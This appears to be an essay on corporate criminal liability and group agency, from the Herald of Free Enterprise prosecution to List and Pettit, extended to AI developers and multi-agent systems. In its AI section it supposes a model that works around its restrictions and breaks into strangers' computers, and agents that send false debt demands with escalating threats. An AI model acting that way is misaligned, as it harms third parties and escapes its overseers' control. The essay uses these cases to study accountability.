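# Corporate guilt without a guilty individual: how the law blames organisations, and what that means for AI

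## How an organisation can do harm that no one in it intended

Under corporate criminal liability, a company itself, as distinct from the people who work for it, can be guilty of a crime. English judges once thought this impossible. Tigar (1990), in *It Does the Crime But Not the Time*, cites a 1701 note in which Chief Justice Holt wrote that a corporation "is not indictable, but the particular members of it are". Courts in England and the United States now accept that a company can commit most crimes. They have least trouble when one employee plainly committed the offence and they need only decide whether the company shares the guilt. Cases are harder when many people each did something slightly wrong, or nothing wrong, and the combined result was a disaster. Such cases now arise at companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI).

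### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water poured in and the ship capsized within minutes of clearing the harbour. The British government's accident record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, records 193 deaths.

*Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), a report by the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, summarises the findings of Mr Justice Sheen's public inquiry. The assistant bosun, whose job was to shut the doors, was asleep in his cabin and missed the call to stations. The chief officer had a duty to make sure the doors were closed, but he took this to mean checking that the assistant bosun was at the controls. Staying to watch would have taken less than three minutes, but officers in his position felt under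 pressure to leave the berth at once. The master, who commanded the ship, followed a system that the senior master had approved, and the ship's standing orders did not mention the doors. The senior master, whose job included making sure the different crews followed the same practice, had issued no order about closing them. Managers ashore had received reports of company ships sailing with open doors and had not acted on them.

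Sheen thought the chief officer's fault was the most immediate of these. But he placed the "underlying or cardinal faults" higher up, with directors who had never asked themselves what orders the safety of their ships required. He wrote that the whole company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness".

An inquest jury found unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 prosecutors charged the company, P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. The trial judge, Mr Justice Turner, ruled that a company could in principle commit manslaughter. 27 days into the trial, he told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals. The prosecution dropped its case against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

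Turner held that the company could be guilty only if somebody senior enough to embody it was personally guilty of manslaughter. He refused to find the company guilty by adding together the faults of several people, none of whom was guilty alone. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, has compared the rule's effect to a jigsaw in which several directors each hold a few pieces of the picture of an obvious risk. The company is not guilty, because no director holds all the pieces.

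The evidence against the remaining defendants, all individuals, was weak. The law at the time required each defendant to have disregarded an "obvious and serious" risk, one that would have occurred to a prudent person in the same trade. P&O's own captains testified that the danger had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described different precautions on their ships, but did not call P&O's system obviously dangerous. "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them," Turner said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The master's lawyer said that the procedures had proved safe on 60,000 crossings.

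The failed prosecution of P&O faced two separate difficulties. Fault was scattered among many people, and the judge refused to add their faults together. The legal standard also depended on what was ordinary in the industry. The Law Commission pointed out that the same evidence would have troubled the prosecution even if faults could have been added together, since P&O's way of working may not have been unusual. If nobody in the trade saw an obvious risk, combining what they saw would not reveal one.

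### What makes an act a crime

A serious crime normally has two elements, the actus reus and the mens rea. The actus reus is the conduct the crime requires, together with any result the conduct must have. For manslaughter, it is an act or omission that causes a death. The mens rea is the guilty state of mind that must accompany the actus reus. If a surgeon and a murderer each cut open a man who then dies, only the mens rea distinguishes them.

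The Model Penal Code of 1962 sorts states of mind into four levels. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote it as a model statute, and many US states have drawn on it. Deaths at sea can illustrate all four levels.

- Purpose: the person's conscious aim is to bring the result about. A shipowner sinks a ship in order to drown a passenger.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not they want it. The owner sinks the ship for the insurance money, knowing that the crew cannot get off.
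- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and runs it anyway. A captain suspects that the bow doors are open and sails without checking, to save time.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but ought to be aware of it. The captain never thinks about the doors, though any reasonable captain would.

For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross departure from proper behaviour, so an ordinary slip is not enough. Under the Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, and killing negligently is a lesser crime. The English and American terms do not match exactly. At the Herald trial, "recklessness" included giving no thought to an obvious risk, which the Code treats as negligence.

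Purpose, knowledge and recklessness each describe a state of mind, and a company has no mind in the ordinary sense. Negligence seems easier to apply to a company because it describes a failure to meet a standard, and an organisation can fail to meet a standard whatever anyone in it was thinking. The Law Commission made this argument in the 1990s, but the English courts would not adopt it on their own authority. In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the Court of Appeal accepted that manslaughter by gross negligence needs no evidence about the defendant's state of mind, but held that a company could commit it only through an identified individual whose own conduct was grossly negligent. The court also refused to add up several managers' lesser failures to establish the company's gross negligence.

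That ruling arose from a rail crash at Southall, west London, in 1997, which killed seven passengers. The driver had missed two warning signals. Two safety systems, each designed to stop a train from passing a red light, were switched off, and there was no second person in the cab. The manslaughter case against the train company failed because there was no guilty individual whose guilt could be attributed to the company. But the company pleaded guilty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to failing to run its business in a way that protected the public from risk. The judge fined it £1.5 million for what he called "a serious fault of senior management".

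The safety charge succeeded where manslaughter failed because the safety offence is close to strict liability, which means liability without proof of mens rea. The prosecution must show that the company exposed people to a risk, and the company escapes conviction only by showing that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent it. In Tigar's account, legislatures created the American counterparts, known as "public welfare" offences, in response to the new dangers of modern industry, so that anyone who took up a dangerous business would answer for its risks, known or not. The drawback is that a conviction conveys less about blame. A strict offence can treat a careful but unlucky company much like a careless one, and the public may have expected a manslaughter conviction rather than one for a safety breach.

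### A company as a defendant

A company can stand trial because it is a legal person, meaning a non-human entity that the law allows to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. It can own a ship, sign a contract, and sue or be sued. Its property and debts are its own, not its shareholders', as the House of Lords settled for English companies in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). In US federal statutes, the word "person" includes corporations unless the context indicates otherwise. Tigar observes that this definition shows at most that a corporation might be prosecuted, and does not help decide when it should be.

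Suing a company is much easier than convicting it. In a civil case, the injured party seeks compensation and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state normally prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt to secure punishment. Civil law also makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was not at fault. The families of people who die in a disaster can therefore often recover damages without showing that anyone senior did anything wrong.

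Some of what a conviction adds is practical. Tigar notes that private claimants rarely have the means to uncover fraud or price-fixing, and that the loss may be spread across so many people that none has enough at stake to sue. A prosecutor can investigate, and victims can then rely on the conviction in their own lawsuits. A criminal charge can also put managers outside their insurance cover and hurt the company in the markets where it raises money. The Law Commission wanted criminal courts to be able to order a company convicted over a death to fix what had caused it.

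A regulator with strong civil powers could do much of this without a criminal trial, but only criminal law supplies condemnation. Tigar quotes the American legal scholar Henry Hart, who defined a crime as conduct that incurs "a formal and solemn pronouncement of the moral condemnation of the community", and warns that this condemnation loses its force if legislatures criminalise marginal business conduct.

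Critics of corporate punishment reply that shareholders, and possibly workers and customers, end up paying the fine although they did nothing wrong. The Law Commission was not persuaded, because shareholders also bear the cost when their company pays damages for breach of contract, and an individual's fine or prison sentence also hurts their family. That is a fair answer to the complaint about side effects, but it doesn't show that the company deserved condemnation. To show that, we need to know what it would mean for a company to be at fault.

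### Cause, blame and payment

Much of the confusion after a disaster comes from failing to separate the questions of who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, and who should pay.

Something is a cause of a disaster if the disaster would not have happened without it. The ferry would have sailed safely if the assistant bosun had woken, if the chief officer had waited, or if the company had required a positive check of the doors before sailing. Britain's Health and Safety Executive told the Law Commission that one person's negligence is rarely the sole cause of a death at work, and that the usual cause is a failure in the system for controlling risk. Lawyers nevertheless tend to stop at the last person who acted freely and treat everything earlier as background. The Commission feared that this habit would let companies off, and proposed a rule that bad management can be a cause of death even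 when an employee's mistake comes later. It argued that a company that organises its work as though its staff never made mistakes is at fault when one of them does.

Blame depends not only on what a person caused but also on what they knew or should have known, and on whether they could have acted differently. This is hard to judge in organisations, a difficulty usually called "the problem of many hands", the name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in a 1980 article on public officials. So many people contribute to what a government does, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Part of the difficulty is that outsiders cannot see who did what. But even perfect records would not always resolve it, because they might show that a hundred people each did a little and none knew what the result would be.

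Thompson argued for holding officials personally responsible more often, according to what each had contributed and could have foreseen, rather than placing the blame on the group. Some respondents to the Law Commission's consultation similarly said that personal liability was the best way to keep managers careful. The Commission replied by citing the Herald trial, where the court could find no guilty individual among the managers of a company that an inquiry had condemned at every level. Whether blame can rest on the organisation itself depends partly on whether a company is a group agent, meaning a group organised so that it forms and acts on judgements of its own.

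An organisation may have to pay for harm that it did not cause or was not to blame for. An insurer pays without having caused anything, and an employer may owe damages for an accident that it did its best to prevent. A large settlement is therefore poor evidence of guilt. After an acquittal such as P&O's, the victims may still receive compensation, and the company may still have helped cause the deaths.

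### Three routes to a company's guilt

Courts and legislatures have tried three ways of getting from harm to a guilty company.

The oldest way to hold a company guilty is to find one guilty person and treat that person's crime as the company's. Under the US rule of respondeat superior, this can be any employee acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Under the English identification doctrine, it must be someone who counts as the company's "directing mind and will". A second way, the doctrine of collective knowledge, is to add up what different employees knew and treat the company as knowing all of it. The third is organisational fault, which bases guilt on the company's own culture, systems or management rather than on individuals.

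The Law Commission favoured holding companies liable for deaths caused by organisational fault. It thought a jury could probably have convicted a company like P&O on that basis, for failing to devise a safe system for its ferries. Parliament took more than a decade to act. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter*, until 6 April 2008 a company could be convicted of manslaughter only if a guilty "controlling mind" was found.

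### Why AI raises the problem twice

Decisions at an AI developer, the company that builds an AI system, involve many people, as they do in any organisation. Suppose one team finds in testing that a new model sometimes works around the restrictions on it. Another team, which has not read those results, connects the model to the internet. Others set up the monitoring months earlier, for a weaker model. If the system then breaks into a stranger's computers, a prosecutor will look for someone who intended the intrusion, or at least knew it was coming, and may find only engineers who each knew part of the situation, like the ships' officers in the Herald case.

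The problem also appears among AI systems. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools, and companies increasingly join several agents into a multi-agent pipeline, in which each passes its work to the next. A debt collector might use one agent to compile a list of overdue accounts from records that contain errors, a second to draft the demands, and a third to send them and escalate the threats when nobody pays. Thousands of people could then receive demands for money they do not owe. Fraud requires dishonesty, but in this case no human at the company has read the letters or knows that the debts are false.

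In the developer's case there are at least people to question, and each could in principle stand trial, as the assistant bosun did. An AI agent is not a legal person in English or US law, so it cannot be a defendant, and the law does not recognise anything inside it as mens rea. A prosecutor looking for one guilty individual in the debt collector's pipeline may therefore find no person at the point where the false demand was made.

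## Whether a group can be blameworthy in its own right

Condemning an organisation when none of its people is guilty makes sense only if an organisation can itself deserve blame. The question of whether a group can be blameworthy is older than the modern debate about companies. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) gives as a standard example the argument after 1945 over whether the German people as a whole were responsible for the atrocities of the war. The philosopher H. D. Lewis argued at the time that only individuals act and that only they are responsible for what they do. But the case for blaming companies begins with the fact that a company, unlike a people, has an established way of making decisions.

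### French's argument from how companies decide

The American philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company can be blameworthy in its own right. He held that a company has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is a chart of posts and levels, which fixes who may decide what. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own, for example when a majority of the board votes for it and it is in line with company policy.

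Suppose the directors of a ferry company vote for faster turnarounds in port. One wants a bonus, another wants to go home, and a third always votes with the chairman. We can truly describe this as three people raising their hands for private reasons. Under the company's rules we can also truly describe it as the company adopting a new timetable in order to carry more passengers, which was no director's reason. French thought that an event is an intentional act if it has a true description under which somebody or something did it for a reason. The company had a reason, so it acted intentionally, and French concluded that it could be morally responsible. (The legal theory of systems intentionality, which infers a company's purposes from its systems, relies on a similar thought.)

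The last step needs more argument, because a cat also acts for reasons and nobody considers it morally blameworthy. Patricia Werhane made this objection in *Persons, Rights and Corporations* (1985) with an imaginary company, Robotron, run entirely by robots and computers. Robotron has everything French's decision structure requires. Werhane thought that acting intentionally might be necessary for being a moral person but could not be enough.

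### List and Pettit's argument

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) adds what French left out. They use "agent" to mean anything that acts on its own beliefs and goals, rather than in the legal sense of a person who acts for another. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Some organised groups are agents.
2. What such a group judges can differ from what its members judge.
3. An agent is responsible for what it does if it can make moral judgements, has the relevant information and controls its choice.
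4. Some organised groups meet those conditions.
5. So some organised groups are responsible for what they do, and this is not just another way of saying that their members are.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) supports the first premise by appealing to the social sciences. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in a game. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has that property. We believe in gravity for the same reason. The argument doesn't apply to every collection of people. Ascribing a goal to the pedestrians in a street explains nothing, and when workers go on strike, the individual workers still act, though they act together. A sceptic can reply that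 we need to talk about a firm's goals only because nobody can keep track of ten thousand employees.

The second premise is better supported, because it has a proof. In Pettit's example, three employees of a company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a workplace safety measure. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

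| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the pay loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee is consistent, since each rejects one premise and therefore the conclusion. The majority view in the bottom row contradicts itself because a different pair of employees accepts each premise. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. If a share *m* of a group accepts each of three premises, the share that accepts all three can be as low as 1 − 3(1 − *m*), which is zero when *m* is two-thirds. A majority for the conclusion is certain only when more than five-sixths of the group accepts each premise.

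The employees can vote on the conclusion alone and keep the pay rise, but then the group has no consistent set of reasons to give. Or they can vote on the premises and follow the logic, but then the group gives up the pay rise even though every member thinks it should not. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can accept every combination of consistent individual views, count all members equally, treat all questions alike and still always produce complete and consistent group judgements. A company that has to keep its contracts and plan for next year cannot go on contradicting itself, so it will sometimes have to hold a view that most of its people reject.

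The group's judgements still depend entirely on what the members think and on the rules for combining their views. But the members' views on a question do not by themselves determine the group's view on it.

The conditions in the third premise need spelling out, since they do most of the work later. In List's version, an entity is fit to be held responsible if it has:

- Moral agency: it can judge its options right or wrong, and respond to those judgements.
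- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it is able to choose between its options.

A cat lacks moral agency, and a brainwashed person may lack the knowledge needed to be blameworthy. Whether a company meets the conditions for blame depends on how it is set up. According to List, a company can use compliance departments and ethics committees to consider a moral objection, answer it and change course. Pettit calls such a company "conversable". List accepts that a company may respond to reasons only because its employees do, but he thinks this doesn't matter as long as reasons affect what the company does.

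### Whether blaming the members leaves something over

List and Pettit argue that a group's members are not always to blame for the whole of a disaster. If they were, blaming the group as well would add little. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines such a "responsibility gap" as a case where something that can act, but that we do not hold responsible, does harm; nobody else is fully responsible for the harm; and a human being who had done the same thing would have been.

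Suppose the employees in the table vote premise by premise and give up the pay rise, and one of them loses a home as a result. Each can say they sincerely opposed the decision, A because the measure would not work, B because there was no serious danger, and C because people could not afford it. They may share some blame for agreeing to vote that way, but that is a different and smaller fault than choosing to impose the loss.

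Pettit's real-life example, the Herald of Free Enterprise, is less convincing. The public inquiry found plenty of individual fault, from the crew up to the directors. The trial revealed a shortage of people who could be convicted of manslaughter, but not necessarily of people to blame. Garrett (1989) thought it unproven that some corporate responsibility cannot, even in principle, be passed down to individuals. That still seems right for most real disasters, where a patient investigator can usually find somebody who should have asked a question.

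When no individual is to blame for a harm, it does not follow that the group is. As List observes, a hurricane can do enormous damage for which no human being is to blame, and we do not blame the hurricane. But the absence of a guilty individual does give us a reason to ask whether the company meets the conditions for responsibility. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that the law is right to hold companies that meet them liable, even for crimes.

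### The objection that only individuals act

Manuel Velasquez has argued since the 1980s that companies are not moral agents. In his view, an act always begins in some person, and a company only shapes and carries out what people intend. *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (Velasquez, 2003) traces a core argument for treating companies as separate moral agents to a fallacy of division, which confuses what is true of a whole with what is true of its parts. He distinguishes intentions that exist in a conscious mind from "as-if" intentions, which we ascribe to other things by analogy or because a rule requires it. The law often ascribes intentions by rule. On this view, a court may treat a company as though it had intended a fraud, but the company intended nothing and cannot deserve to be condemned for it.

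List gives a functionalist answer, on which a state counts as a belief or a goal because of the role it plays in guiding behaviour, whether neurons, circuits or committees play that role. The two sides disagree about what minds are, and facts about companies are unlikely to settle that. The pay vote poses some difficulty for Velasquez, since the decision to give up the rise did not start as anyone's intention. He could reply that somebody intended to adopt the voting procedure.

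Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, tries to do without group agents. When we say that the US Supreme Court ruled against segregation, he argues, we mean that each justice, acting in that role, contributed to the ruling. Any blame that falls on a group must likewise consist entirely of blame for its members. In his view, individuals can still be fully responsible for what they do together. If ten men beat another to death, each is fully responsible, and recruiting more attackers would not reduce anyone's guilt. He also argues that if a company could be guilty without its members having to do anything about it, blaming the company would be pointless, because only its members can change what it does.

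That argument is good, but it does not require the members to have been at fault. New directors who take over after a disaster have a duty to put the company right even though they had no part in what happened. Ludwig's strongest examples also involve people who share a plan. He extends the account to harm that people foresee without intending it, but his chapter leaves aside hierarchy, delegation and the duties of particular jobs, which were the source of the difficulty at Zeebrugge. Nobody on the ship planned to sail with the doors open, and most of the crew did not know they were open.

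List holds that individual members can also be responsible for what a group does, by carrying it out knowingly and willingly, by authorising it (as a director or owner does), or by having designed the organisation. Someone who contributed unwittingly, by carrying out one part of the procedure, helped to cause the harm but may not be to blame for it.

### Companies and guilty feelings

Amy Sepinwall, who works on law and business ethics, accepts more of the case for corporate agency than Velasquez does, but she still thinks blaming a company is misplaced. In her account, blaming someone partly means calling on them to feel guilt. A company can apologise and pay compensation, but it has no feelings, so it cannot feel guilty about what it did.

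Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess replied in "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017) by asking what guilt is for. A person who feels guilt recognises having done wrong, gives that fact weight in later decisions, and is disposed to apologise, make amends and behave differently. They argue that a company can have states that play the same role. It can conclude through its own procedures that it did wrong, keep that conclusion on record after staff change, and reorganise itself accordingly. A company lacks the unpleasant sensation of guilt, but they deny that accountability depends on it.

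If the point of blame is to get a wrongdoer to acknowledge a wrong and reform, this reply seems to me mostly successful. It is much less convincing if wrongdoers deserve to suffer, since a company cannot suffer. But criminal courts have never required guilty feelings for a conviction, and remorse matters mainly to the sentence.

The role of consciousness also raises a problem about corporate rights. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* takes Pettit's requirements for moral agency (autonomy, normative judgement and self-control) and argues that if companies meet them, a liberal democracy ought to let companies vote. List can answer this because he holds that an entity matters for its own sake only if it is conscious or could become so, and that companies should have whatever rights are useful to beings who do matter. But he must then say that consciousness is essential to having rights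 of one's own and irrelevant to being blamed, and Sepinwall would ask him why.

### Innocent shareholders and staff

The complaint that a company's fine falls on innocent people is strongest for someone who owns a few shares through a pension and has never heard of the decision that led to the fine. The Law Commission's comparison with a convicted person's family is imperfect, because a prisoner bears most of the sentence, while other people pay for all of a company's fine.

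A better reply separates the verdict from the penalty. A court that convicts a company does not declare its shareholders guilty, and what they lose through a fine is no more a punishment than what they lose when a product fails. Still, a judge who sets a large fine knows that shareholders will bear it, and has to justify that. Some penalties are aimed more precisely at the company itself. A court could order it to change its procedures, or a regulator could withdraw permission for the activity it carried on badly, though even this may put people out of work.

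Hasnas (2012) goes further. Judging the debate by its practical consequences, he concludes that corporate moral responsibility is ethically acceptable only when it has no practical significance. We could then call a company blameworthy as long as nothing followed from it. I doubt anyone would want a criminal law on those terms, but the objection is right that showing a company is at fault does not by itself justify any particular way of making people bear the consequences.

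### From mobs to committees of AI agents

Whether a group meets List and Pettit's conditions depends on what kind of group it is. A mob that smashes shop windows may contain many people with the same aim, but it has no procedure for forming judgements as a group and no way to carry them over to the next day. It is not an agent, so it cannot have moral agency, and blame goes to the rioters. A market is closer to being an agent because its prices respond to what thousands of traders know, which is a little like having beliefs. But it has no goal of its own, and nobody can reason with it about a price that ruins a farmer. It is therefore not an agent either, and the questions of knowledge and control do not arise.

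A firm can meet List's conditions. P&O's ferry business had managers who could judge whether a practice was safe, reports of ships sailing with open doors, and the power to order a check. It used these capacities badly, which is what we ordinarily mean by fault. A letterbox company with a single owner is a legal person, but it does not meet the conditions because it has no judgements apart from the owner's.

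A bank could use a committee of three AI agents to decide on loans. Each agent judges whether an applicant's income is genuine, whether the applicant can afford the repayments, and whether the collateral is sound. A fixed rule takes the majority answer to each question and approves the loan if all three majority answers are yes. As in Pettit's table, the committee could approve a loan that each agent would have refused. It is arguably a group agent, with judgements, a goal and a way of acting on them. It may have the relevant information, and it has some control if its decisions take effect without anyone's approval. But it lacks moral agency. If an applicant complains that the result is unfair, the rule cannot take the complaint into account, because no step in it depends on fairness.

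We could add such a step and let the committee revise its rule in response to objections. Today's language models discuss right and wrong fluently, so they could produce the moral judgements this requires. On List's account, the committee would begin to qualify if those judgements reliably governed its decisions. Velasquez would say that the change had only improved the imitation.

Thousands of AI agents with different owners, trading small tasks with one another, are more like the market. The swarm has no common goal, no common set of judgements and no way of deciding to stop, so it is not a group agent and also cannot be a moral agent. This can change, however. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents both to form group agents, as people form corporations, and to interact as traders do. They propose watching such networks for stable, closely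 connected clusters, as a possible sign that general intelligence is emerging from the combination of agents. Such a cluster might also be the point at which a swarm starts to have its own judgements.

### Comparing companies with AI systems

In a 2021 paper, List applies the theory of group agents to AI. Companies and autonomous AI systems are both non-human things that pursue goals and affect people's lives. List even suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and rules instead of electronics. He argues that if we accept that some companies can be responsible, what an AI system is made of is not enough reason to rule out that it could be responsible too. He did not think the AI systems of the time met the conditions for responsibility.

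The worry behind the comparison comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines that keep learning create a responsibility gap. In his view, their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what such machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. List thinks that unpredictability alone is not an excuse, and he is surely right. A company that knowingly releases an unpredictable system has taken a risk, and we can ask whether that risk was reasonable. But List also thinks that even if everyone involved takes proper care, the system might still do harm of a kind for which we would blame a human being.

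List's remedy is for regulators to license autonomous AI systems for high-stakes work only if the systems are fit to be held responsible, or if a legal representative takes on the responsibility in full. If a system is not fit, its owner or operator could be strictly liable for any harm it causes. Without such a rule, List warns, people will delegate risky decisions to machines and then blame the algorithm.

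*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply in the same journal, objects to both halves of the rule. Requiring moral agency could bar a diagnostic system that makes fewer mistakes than doctors, even though a regulator could test it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. Transferring liability looks unfair, because List's own premise is that the people concerned are not fully to blame. If the company that built the system takes on the liability, this is ordinary corporate responsibility, and the analogy with group agents adds nothing. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate patients instead.

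The reply also points out a weakness in the analogy: a group that does wrong has members who accepted positions of responsibility, whereas an AI system has no members. List concedes the difference but argues that if a system's decisions are not made up of human decisions, there is even less reason to expect human blame to cover them. The reply mostly assumes that everyone was careful. If the developer had in fact been careless, insurance would meet the victims' needs but leave nobody to condemn.

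In 2019, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack the autonomy needed for responsibility, because its engineers had given it its values. List compares a system's designers to parents, who do not normally answer for what their adult children do. But parents cannot specify what their children will want, and a developer tries to do something close to that. The comparison is therefore least persuasive on the most important question, whether a developer can disclaim responsibility by blaming its product.

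The debate has since turned to groups that contain both people and machines. The first talk on the programme of the University of Oxford's 2025 conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, was about whether such a group can be blameworthy. Fourie, writing in 2026, still considers the moral agency of companies contested and thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent. He separates both questions from legal agency, which is the power to change rights and duties by acting. Companies have had that power for centuries, while philosophers disagreed about whether they were moral agents.

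## Company guilt borrowed from one guilty person

Courts were convicting companies decades before philosophers such as Peter French argued that a company can deserve blame. The courts relied on attribution, a legal rule that treats one person's act or state of mind as the company's own. American and English courts disagree about how senior that person must be.

### The New York Central's sugar rebates

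In the early 1900s, American railroads had to publish their freight rates and charge every customer the published price. Big customers often got secret refunds, called rebates, which let them undercut smaller competitors. Congress strengthened the ban on rebates in the Elkins Act of 1903.

Fred Pomeroy, the assistant traffic manager of the New York Central railroad, arranged for the American Sugar Refining Company to get back part of what it paid to ship sugar from New York to Detroit. The railroad's published rate was normally 23 cents per 100 pounds, according to Casebriefs' *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States*. The trial court convicted both Pomeroy and the railroad. The newspaper report *Rocky Road for Rebaters* gives the railroad's fine as $108,000, which was $18,000 for each of six offences. When the sugar company stood trial for accepting $20,000 in rebates,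 its lawyer protested that American law had no precedent for such an enormous penalty.

Under the Elkins Act, anything a railroad's employee did "within the scope of his employment" also counted as the railroad's act. The railroad argued that this was unconstitutional because a fine on the company punished innocent stockholders without a hearing, and because the statute took away the presumption of innocence.

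The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 1909. As Tigar recounts, the Court acknowledged that Chief Justice Holt had thought a corporation incapable of crime, but said modern authority disagreed. It quoted a treatise that called a company an "invisible, intangible essence of air" that could still level mountains and run railroad cars. The Court reasoned that if a company can do these things through its people, it can also intend them that way. Civil law already made employers pay for wrongs that employees did on the job, even against orders, because the employees had acted for the employer's benefit. The Court considered punishing the employer as well to be "only a step farther".

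This was a long step, because a conviction condemns the defendant, which an award of damages need not do. The Court based its decision on public policy, and its reasoning does not show that anyone but Pomeroy deserved condemnation. Companies did most of the country's business, and Congress could hardly stop rebates by punishing only the employees who arranged them. The Court did make an exception for some crimes that "in their nature cannot be committed by corporations". Later writers have usually included bigamy, perjury, rape and murder among them.

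The American legal scholar W. Robert Thomas calls the decision the start of an accidental doctrine. He explains in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow* (2021) that Congress had written the attribution rule into the Elkins Act without giving a reason, and the Court merely upheld it. Lower courts then applied the same rule under statutes that contained no such wording, and by 1943 the Supreme Court considered an explicit statement from Congress "superfluous". A clause about railroad employees had become the general federal rule, respondeat superior, although Congress had never voted to make it one.

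### What a federal prosecutor has to prove

To convict a company under respondeat superior, a prosecutor must show that:

- an employee, or someone else acting for the company, committed every element of the crime, including the mens rea;
- that person was acting within the scope of the job;
- that person meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

The employee's rank doesn't matter. In *CIT Corp v. United States* (1945), the appeal court ruled that even a branch manager could make a large national company guilty of conspiring to submit false loan documents to a federal agency.

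An employee can be acting within the scope of the job without having permission to break the law. A delivery driver who bribes an inspector to pass the company's van is probably acting within that scope. A driver who robs a shop between deliveries is on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834, and the company is not guilty of the robbery.

The benefit requirement excludes fewer cases than one would expect. Tigar gives *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962) as the leading case. Under it, the employee's hope of benefiting the company is enough, even if the crime costs the company money, but an employee who betrays the company for private profit does not make it guilty. Thomas argues that courts have since removed most of the requirement's force by asking only whether the company could have benefited. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California*,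 as Thomas describes it, an employee siphoned off company money and shared it with a politician friend. The appeal court held the company criminally liable even though the company was also the victim.

### Disobeying the company's orders

Companies have tried to defend themselves by showing that they had forbidden the crime. The case usually cited against this defence is *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states.

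Hotels, restaurants and their suppliers in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions to the city. It asked suppliers to contribute 1% of their revenue from member hotels. To help collect the money, the hotels agreed to favour suppliers who paid and to buy less from those who did not. An agreement of this kind is a boycott and is illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.

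Western International Hotels was the company that appealed, despite the name of the case. Its president testified that the boycott was against company policy. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant said that they had twice told the hotel's purchasing agent not to take part. The purchasing agent confirmed this, but admitted that he had threatened a supplier anyway, out of anger and personal pique towards the supplier's representative.

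The trial judge told the jury that a company is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their employment, even against its instructions. The jury convicted, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that Congress had wanted to stimulate "a maximum effort by owners and managers" to make their staff obey the Act. Antitrust crimes are usually meant to raise profits, which the company keeps. Owners press managers for results and managers press everyone below them, which makes a general instruction to respect antitrust law one of the easiest to ignore. The individuals responsible are also hard to identify in a large decentralised business, and punishing them deters little.

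The court added that the company could not clear itself by issuing instructions without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". The court's rule contains no exception for reasonable care, although this remark sounds like one and might give hope to a company that had policed its purchasing agent closely. It is also hard to see how an employee acting out of pique was trying to benefit his employer, unless it was enough that his threat added the hotel's weight to the boycott. One of the court's reasons for its ruling was that the Sherman Act, under which the case was brought, does not normally require a specific intent to break the law. Other federal courts have nevertheless convicted companies of other crimes that their employees committed against orders.

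Western International also pointed out that the jury had acquitted its hotel manager. The court thought this irrelevant, because the manager's acts and statements could still count against the company.

### The Model Penal Code's narrower rule

The Model Penal Code limits company guilt because its drafters thought federal law made companies guilty too easily. Under section 2.07, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the crime. A high managerial agent is an officer, or someone with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy.

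Suppose a salesman at a national chain lies to customers to meet a target, and nobody above him knows. The chain is guilty of his fraud under the federal rule, but under the Code it would be guilty only if someone near the top had joined in, or had known of the risk and let it continue.

The Code keeps the wider rule for minor offences and for crimes in other statutes that a legislature plainly meant to apply to companies. For these, any employee's crime on the job can make the company guilty. But the company has a defence if the high managerial agent in charge of that part of the business used due diligence to prevent the crime. A company can also be guilty of failing to perform a specific duty that the law places on companies, such as filing a report.

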